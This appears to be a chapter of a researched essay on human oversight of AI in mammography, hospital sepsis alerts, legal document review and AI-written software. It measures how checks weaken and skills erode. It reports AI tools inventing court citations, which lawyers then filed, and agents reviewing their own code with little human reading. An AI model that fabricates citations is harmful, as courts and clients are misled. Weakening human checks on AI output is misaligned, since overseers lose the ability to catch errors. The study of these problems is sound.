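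MASAI tested an entire screening workflow, so it does not show how often radiologists caught the software's errors. For about 90% of the women in the AI group, the software replaced the second radiologist, who might have noticed what the first one missed. That left one radiologist as the only human check on both the software and their own reading. The trial also could not show how radiologists who trained with AI would do this work, since those who took part had presumably learned to read mammograms without it.

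### How readers can be misled while screening improves

The experiments and the trial are consistent, because software can make radiologists worse at finding the cancers it misses and better at finding the rest. This example uses the Nottingham percentages for the cancers the software misses. The other numbers are invented to bring the totals close to MASAI's. Suppose 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer and the software marks 900 of the cancers.

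| | Found among the 900 it marks | Found among the 100 it misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without software | 666 (74%) | 71 (71%) | 737 |
| Radiologists with software | 765 (85%) | 39 (39%) | 804 |

The share of cancers missed by the software that radiologists catch falls by almost half, but the programme finds 67 more cancers overall. The software helps to find cancers in 99 women, while cancers in 32 other women go unseen because of it. A count of the total cancers found would not show those 32.

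On these numbers, radiologists would find fewer cancers with the software than without it only if the software missed more than about 26% of them. At a 30% miss rate, for example, they would find 71% of cancers with it and 73% without it. A program that performs well in a trial could later pass the 26% threshold, for example after a faulty update or on images from a new type of X-ray machine. The weakened check would matter most then, as at the invented accountancy firm.

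A screening programme could take a long time to notice that its software was missing cancers, because interval cancers appear over the two years after a clear mammogram. A fall in the number of cancers found at screening would show up sooner, but as in Poland, it could also reflect a change in who was screened. Radiologists could help tell the two apart by reading a random sample of each month's mammograms before anyone sees the software's marks. If they repeatedly found cancers that the software had not marked, the fault would become clear within months. These readings would also keep the radiologists in practice.

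## The sepsis warning built into hospital record systems

Hospital staff usually notice sepsis-warning software only when it raises an alert, so they can't check for missed cases the way radiologists who use AI can. Those radiologists still look at every mammogram, whether or not the software marks it.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs resemble those of many milder illnesses.

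Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, built a sepsis warning into the software where staff keep notes, orders and test results. It developed the first model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Each hospital decides which score triggers an alert (MedCity News, 2021). By 2021, 170 Epic customers, with hundreds of hospitals among them, used the model. Staff did not have to open another program or enter extra data, so the model had several of Star and Ruhleder's marks of infrastructure from the day a hospital switched it on.

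### The test at Michigan

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports the main results. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).

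They used the *area under the curve* (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from those without. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documents and earlier reports.

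Michigan used an alert threshold of 6. The table converts the results to 1,000 hospital stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it flagged 18% of all stays. An alert raised the chance that a patient had sepsis only from 7% to 12%, and a patient without an alert still had a 5% chance. The alerts also added little to what clinicians already knew. Only 183 stays, or 7% of the sepsis cases, involved a flagged patient who had not received antibiotics in time.

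The model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will work well at another.

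### Why staff on the wards could not find the problem

Nurses could easily notice that most alerts were false, but even a good model produces many false alarms when a condition is rare. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at four health systems, with thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The model was better at separating patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUC 0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85). Yet only 20% of flagged patients at MetroHealth had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer there. A nurse who moved from Oregon to Cleveland would see a larger share of false alarms and might wrongly conclude that the model worked worse in Cleveland.

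Missed cases are even harder to notice. A doctor who diagnoses sepsis in a patient without an alert has little reason to look up the old scores, and each doctor sees only some of these patients. Researchers had to choose a definition of sepsis, find all 2,552 hospital stays that met it and check the stored scores to discover that the model missed 67% of cases. Sánchez makes a similar point, that clinicians can recognise an obvious contradiction in one patient, but routine use of Epic's model did not reveal that its scores were unreliable across the whole group.

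The alerts could also look more useful than they were. Epic had trained the model on billing codes, counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, and included antibiotics among the inputs. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the order could raise the score and trigger an alert that seemed to confirm the doctor's judgement.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes another Michigan study, of 77,000 patients, that measured this effect. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model's accuracy was 87% when researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they used only data from before the first order for a blood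 culture. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the median alert in two county emergency departments in Texas came zero minutes ahead of sepsis.

The model's performance therefore depended partly on clinicians' skill. If they had started waiting for an alert before ordering tests, the model would have lost much of the information that made its scores useful.

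### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic replied that the 2021 analysis had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, while a higher one would give ward staff fewer false alarms. It also said the formula was not secret, since customers' administrators could see it in full.

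The threshold does affect false alarms. According to Epic figures quoted in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019), 16% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40. But a higher threshold at Michigan could only have increased the number of missed cases, and it would have left the AUC at 0.63, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The definition of sepsis explains more of the disagreement. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a Michigan researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition, based on billing codes alone, was imprecise.

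Even a mediocre warning can help if it reaches people who can act on it. In a randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, patients received antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the warnings. Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed the trial in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Healthcare IT News).

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version adopted an international definition of sepsis, according to a company statement in the AI Incident Database. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. In the four-system study, which covered 227,091 encounters, the new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But at the thresholds that caught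 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The study did not test whether the model saved lives.

To reach that 60%, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases than Emory did. All four systems had trained the model on their own patients, so the results may not apply to hospitals that skip this step. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

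### Who was responsible

Epic chose the training data and the definition of sepsis. Each hospital decided whether to switch the model on, and a committee or manager there set the threshold and chose who would receive alerts. The nurse or doctor who received an alert then had to decide what to do about it.

Michigan had the people and authority to oversee the model. Karandeep Singh, who headed its Clinical Intelligence Committee, was also one of the researchers on the 2021 study. During the first wave of COVID-19, daily alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, or about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan's nurses said the volume felt unmanageable, and the hospital paused the alerts. Although the nurses could see that there were too many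 alerts, only the organisation could measure how many cases the model missed.

Elsewhere, the same division of work could produce accountability diffusion. Epic could say that hospitals had to tune the model, and hospitals could say that they had relied on Epic's accuracy figures. If a nurse dismisses an alert and the patient dies of sepsis, the record may show the dismissal, but not that about seven in eight alerts were false or that someone else chose the alert threshold. The nurse, who had the least control over the system, could then become a moral crumple zone, although the validation studies did not examine who took the blame when treatment came too late.

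US regulators placed different duties on each party:

- **Epic:** In 2022 the FDA issued non-binding guidance that treated software that raises alarms about sepsis as a medical device. A 2024 federal rule required developers of certified record systems to give users information for evaluating AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.
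- **The hospital and its committee:** Another 2024 rule required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by decision-support tools. Neither 2024 rule required them to test a model's accuracy on their own patients or told a committee how to set a threshold.
- **The nurse or doctor:** The ordinary professional duty of reasonable care applied, as it does to a doctor who acts on a computer-read ECG.

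The FDA guidance and the two 2024 rules came after the hospital stays in the Michigan study.

### Which hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals to measure how common local testing was. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate risks such as sepsis or a missed appointment. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

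Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the 2023 and 2024 surveys. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from their record-system supplier. Nong's testing figures appear to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. Including hospitals that tested only some or a few raises the 2023 shares to 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. Testing became more thorough in 2024 but varied greatly by type of hospital. The last three columns of the table cover only hospitals that used predictive models.

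| Hospitals in 2024 | Used predictive models | Tested most or all for accuracy | Tested most or all for bias | Evaluated or monitored most or all in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |

The gap in accuracy testing between system hospitals and independent ones grew from 2023 to 2024. The share that tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in multi-hospital systems and fell from 44% to 41% in independent hospitals. Independent hospitals are not necessarily poor, but Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins also tested more often. Nong told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources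 buy products off the shelf that may suit a very different group of patients. Many of these hospitals never had the capacity to oversee the software. Some avoid the problem by not using predictive models, but they also miss any benefits.

Small hospitals would struggle to test a sepsis model even if they hired a statistician, because they have too few cases. If a hospital has 500 admissions a year, 25 of them with sepsis, and the model catches 8, the measured detection rate is 32%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 52%. Michigan, by comparison, had 2,552 cases. Small hospitals could get a clearer answer by pooling their data with similar hospitals.

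The survey may also overstate how much testing takes place. It relied on hospitals' own reports, and 51% of those surveyed responded in 2024. A hospital could count a test on data from its wider health system, even though the sepsis model's accuracy varied between hospitals. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, yet 15% did not know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy.

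About three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, such as an AI committee and department heads. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where separate teams check one another's work. But each group could also be assuming that another has done the evaluation, and the survey results don't show which is happening.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, but they do not report how many tested it. The most common use of generative AI was drafting notes from recordings of patients' visits. A hospital can check old sepsis scores against later diagnoses, but to check a drafted note, someone has to compare it with what people said during the visit.

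### Protecting independent judgement in 2026

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Eric Poon, Duke Health's chief health information officer, told a conference, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," and asked which skills clinicians need to retain (Tanner). Banner Health, an American hospital system, examined every AI tool before it reached trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). In the AMA's *AI moving fast health systems need guardrails*, an Ochsner Health executive recommended dedicated AI committees, which can keep staff from using unapproved tools.

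DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule* describes a more direct rule at The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, where staff had to be able to do a task without AI before they could use AI for it. Sam Amirfar, the hospital's chief medical and information officer, compared this to children learning multiplication before they use calculators. The rule could help prevent never-skilling, but it would do less about skill erosion unless the hospital also checked, years later, that staff could still do the task without AI.

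The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that doctors must keep responsibility for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). To do this well, doctors need to know how often a tool is wrong for patients like theirs, and usually only the hospital or an outside group can work that out. Nurses could record at routine checks whether they suspect sepsis before they see the model's score, as radiologists do when they read mammograms before seeing the software's marks. The hospital could then learn which cases the nurses caught and the model missed.

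## Lawyers, document review and fabricated citations

A hospital has to search through old records to find the sepsis cases its model missed. For more than a decade, lawyers have been able to check some of their software more easily, by reading a random sample of the documents it set aside.

That software sorts documents for lawsuits. Each side usually has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, and a company may have to search millions of emails to find them. Law firms used to pay junior or temporary lawyers to read them all. In *predictive coding*, also called technology-assisted review, a lawyer who knows the case marks a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant. The program learns which features go with each label and scores the rest for relevance. The lawyer corrects some of the scores and the program learns again, until further rounds find little new. People then read the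 high-scoring documents and leave most of the others unread.

In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, became the first American judge to approve the method in a written opinion, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. The English High Court approved it in 2016, in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*, for cases where its cost is proportionate.

Suppose the software ranks a million documents, and lawyers find 36,000 relevant ones among the top 100,000. They then read 1,500 documents drawn at random from the other 900,000, and 15 of these (1%) are relevant. That suggests the software missed about 9,000, so the search found 36,000 of roughly 45,000 relevant documents, or 80%. Lawyers call this share *recall*. With a sample of this size, true recall could plausibly be between 71% and 88%.

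The audit firms that the UK regulator examined had no comparable figure for their AI tools. But the recall estimate depends on the judgement of the lawyers who read the sample, and recall gives a trivial memo the same weight as a decisive email.

### Work that a machine could do

American employers don't have to pay overtime to people who practise law. David Lola, a lawyer on a temporary contract, sued the law firm Skadden Arps for overtime, arguing that his document review did not count as practising law. He alleged that he worked under close supervision and mostly looked for search terms and sorted documents into categories, according to Law and the Workplace's *Second Circuit Revives Contract Attorneys Misclassification Suit* (2015).

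A trial judge dismissed the claim, but a federal appeals court revived it in July 2015. The court held that practising law in North Carolina, where Lola worked, requires "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment". Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work* quotes the court's statement that a person is not practising law if a machine could perform their review tasks entirely.

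The ruling is narrower than that sentence suggests. Both sides had agreed at the hearing to the point about machines, so the judges did not have to decide it. They also had to accept Lola's description of his work as true at that stage, as Farrell Fritz's *When Do Contract Attorneys “Practice Law”?* explains. The parties later settled, so no court established what he had actually done.

Simon, Lindsay and colleagues (2018) nonetheless analysed the ruling's long-term effect on lawyers' monopoly over legal work. Taken literally, the test shrinks lawyers' jurisdiction whenever software improves, even if no rival profession claims the work. The word "entirely" limits this effect, because a machine has not done the whole task if a lawyer has to check its draft. Lawyers can therefore keep the work by insisting that it needs their review, whether or not they review it well. They also keep the responsibility,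 because under US federal rules a lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies having made a reasonable inquiry, regardless of who or what sorted the documents.

### Invented cases

Generative AI can write legal arguments, but it sometimes cites court decisions that do not exist. In the first prominent example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited several cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

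In June 2025 the English High Court ruled on two similar cases in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless client. In the other, a solicitor had filed research done by his client, and 18 of its 45 citations were to nonexistent cases. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that this duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's research. It referred both lawyers to their regulators.

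American judges have made the same kind of mistake. In July 2025, federal judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. The judges later told a US senator that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

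Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of such decisions. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, as Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported. The legal data company Vaquill analysed a slightly earlier version, from October. Of its 1,492 American entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' share is therefore a large minority, and the number has risen quickly:

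| Year | US entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

*AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions that discuss invented material, some of which record only a warning. Charlotin notes that the database does not track fake citations beyond these decisions. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so we cannot calculate an error rate from the counts.

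A tracker of British AI hallucination cases kept by the barrister Lee reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). In one recent case, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist. The reference apparently came from an AI response during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). AI is background infrastructure here because a lawyer can receive an AI answer from a search engine without choosing to open an AI tool.

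### Why a fake citation is weak evidence of lost skill

Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes and almost no legal expertise. Lawyers who file fake cases have usually skipped this check, and haste or misplaced trust explains that better than a loss of ability, as with Deloitte's Australian report. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* mentions a federal prosecutor with a 30-year career who reportedly used AI to catch up on a filing in 2026 and then resigned.

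The timing also counts against skill erosion as the cause. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 to 207 in one year, which fits the spread of a new tool much better than a slow decline in skill. The 885 entries for people representing themselves are not evidence of erosion, because most of those people never had a lawyer's training.

The cases do show a loss of practice, the second step of the argument. A lawyer who had tried to read the cited decisions would have found that they did not exist. Reading decisions is also how lawyers learn to judge whether an earlier case supports a client's position. If lawyers stop reading decisions, their judgement may suffer years later, but a count of fake citations cannot show whether it has.

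Misdescriptions of real cases are harder to catch than fabricated cases. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware decision of November 2026, a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), his correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. Because the cases were real, searching for their names would not have exposed the error, and someone had to read and understand them.

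### Experiments on reasoning and checking

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota ran the most direct test of whether AI weakens legal reasoning. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes their randomised trial of about 100 students in the later years of law school. Working from a packet of sources on an unfamiliar topic, the students completed four tasks:

1. They wrote a memo summarising the law. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
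2. They answered multiple-choice questions with no AI and no sources.
3. They wrote a second memo applying the law to new facts, without AI.
4. They revised the second memo, and everyone used AI.

Students who used AI for the first memo understood the law no less well than the others and wrote better second memos without it. The professors had predicted that these students would do worse once they lost the AI. One of the professors, Daniel Schwarcz, said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage disappeared after they adjusted for the quality of the first memo. He concluded that AI had helped students understand the law, and that this understanding carried over to the second memo.

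The AI group could also have written better memos because they had better notes, even if they understood the law no better. Midwest Frontier AI points out that students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group still had AI-assisted work to draw on. The multiple-choice test avoids this problem, but its reported result is only that AI did no harm.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the sources and write a memo. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages and that those students took 69 minutes on average. That average doesn't show that they had enough time, because people who feel rushed may also finish just before the deadline.

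In the final task, AI improved the weaker memos, but many of the stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made their wording less precise, though he called this speculation. If he is right, this looks like automation bias.

The experiment lasted about three hours, so it could not detect skill erosion or never-skilling. The students had also already learned legal reasoning, and their instructions told them to check the AI's answer against the sources. Schwarcz said that long-term harm to skills is still a big risk and that there are no data on it. He is wary of letting first-year students use AI too early. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, students working at law firms over the summer, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year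 earlier.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested error detection instead. A court can grant a plaintiff a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, as usually happens in Los Angeles debt cases. No opposing lawyer looks for mistakes, so court staff are the main check. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review case files with or without an AI system that recommended whether each legal requirement was met and showed the supporting passages.

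| Defect in the file | Reviews with the defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Should be corrected first | 44 | 86% | 89% |

Students with AI were also about 26% faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted some on points that unaided students got right. There were few serious defects, but the result is the opposite of what the mammography experiments found when AI missed a cancer. One reason may be that the legal AI pointed to specific passages, which students could check faster than they could search the whole file.

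The real court did much worse than either group. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to block judgment, and the court had granted all six. Its staff had months of experience but only about four minutes per case, whereas the students had up to ten minutes and a checklist. The court's misses are more likely due to lack of time than to lost skill.

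People may also check more after they have seen AI fail. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. These are self-reports, and students may have found the fabrications because they already checked more. Still, the result is consistent with the case of the Finnish accountants, who almost never saw their software make a mistake and stopped checking it.

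### The lawyer who signs

Courts and professional bodies hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty to the court to their use of generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand what a tool can and cannot do, and managers must set clear policies on its use. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

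That flexible standard depends on lawyers knowing how reliable their tools are. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that specialised legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better, but Vaquill reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with errors by a lawyer who had used one of these tools. The court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal company sells the tool.

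Judges have become less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse. One said so when he fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Among the 158 with a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

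Lawyers who admit the error early tend to fare better. In June 2026 another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI when they tried to correct the filing.

Most of these lawyers had the authority and the means to check every citation, so they are not moral crumple zones. Their employers are sometimes treated more leniently. In *Leiske*, the judge spared the firm because it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. That lawyer had some power, since he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. But a junior lawyer whose firm allowed an hour for a long brief would be in a much weaker position, and a written policy could protect the firm that set the deadline. The judges in *Ayinde*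 tried to prevent this by telling the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers that guidance alone was not enough and that they had to take practical measures.

Court rules have changed less uniformly. UNC Law Library reports that in 2026 one southern US state began requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. One federal appeals court considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it, while another required only the firm it had sanctioned to certify its filings, for two years. A certificate adds a second signature to a document the lawyer is already responsible for. It may remind a busy lawyer to check the citations, but a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it can do the same with the certificate.

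### Whether fewer fake citations are reaching the courts

Charlotin's figures have started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he does not think there are many cases "all things considered".

Some of the fall probably reflects delays in finding decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 quarters from November's total leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have added about 230 after the year ended, an increase of a third. If the third quarter of 2026 also grew by a third, it would reach about 500, more than the first quarter's current count. Charlotin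 may find decisions faster now than he did in 2025, so the decline could still be real, but it will take several months to know.

Better models would explain a real decline, though progress has not been steady. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its legal citations, a higher rate than some earlier models. If the risk were independent for each citation, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented case, compared with 18% at a 1% rate. Newer models also tend to cite more cases, and less familiar ones, which take longer to check.

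A fall of this kind would come from a lower error rate in the software, and it could happen even if lawyers caught the same share of errors as before, or a smaller one. Law firms could measure that share much as they measure document review, by drawing a random sample of finished briefs and asking a lawyer who had not worked on them to read every cited decision. They would then compare the remaining errors with those the original reviewers had corrected in the drafts.

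## Software engineers who review AI-written code

Courts still require a lawyer to sign each brief, but at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, a program determines whether a person has to approve a change to some of the company's software. AI writes most of that software. Engineers who used to write code by hand now direct AI agents and check what they produce, though other agents increasingly do the checking.

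### Who writes the code and who checks it

An engineer proposes a change to a product's code by opening a *pull request*, which colleagues can inspect. Traditionally, a colleague read and commented on the new lines before the author *merged* the change into the product. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can *revert* it, which restores the earlier code.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to company figures reported in *The 80% Threshold* (2026). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) puts the share at about 90% for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code, which engineers approved, in April 2026, up from 50% in autumn 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Shares elsewhere are probably lower. In a survey by the company Sonar, 1,149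 technology professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

People cannot read everything that agents now write. In Anthropic's main code repository, the number of changes per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The Claude Code team, which has its own repository, has moved most of the reading to machines. Wang describes the path of a typical change:

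1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change before anyone opens a pull request.
2. The tests run again, several agents look for bugs, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. A separate security review can block the change.
3. A classifier rates the risk and asks for approval from two people, one person or nobody. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person.
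4. Anthropic's staff use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly switch off or revert whatever goes wrong.

The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. An agent also commonly handles reviewers' comments (Osmani, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, 2026), so a change may already have been corrected when its author returns to it. People still review legal questions, security and product decisions, according to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026).

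Other companies are moving the same way. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers were struggling.

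Better evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If engineers had started approving whatever the agents wrote, reviews would probably have become shorter and comments rarer.

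Human review was often thin anyway. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that only 16% of Anthropic's pull requests received substantive comments before the company introduced its AI reviewer, and 54% did afterward. Engineers' output had already grown quickly when the reviewer was introduced, so the 16% may not describe review before AI, but it is a reason not to assume that people used to catch most errors.

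### A trial of learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether engineers learn less when AI helps them. The 52 participants were engineers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic's summary, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

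The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The widest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the part of the quiz closest to a reviewer's job. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which the researchers suspect is how they learned to debug. This supports the argument's second step, that doing the work builds the skill to judge it.

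The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six styles.

| Style of AI use | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked AI a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
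| Had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three styles averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The top score comes from only two people. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but participants chose their own styles, and stronger programmers may have asked better questions.

Other trials found different average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a supervised trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. It also cites trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance improved immediate results but harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In the Minnesota trial, law students who used AI understood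 the law at least as well as those who didn't. Most of these results fit the idea that people learn less when AI does the thinking for them, but to test it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using AI.

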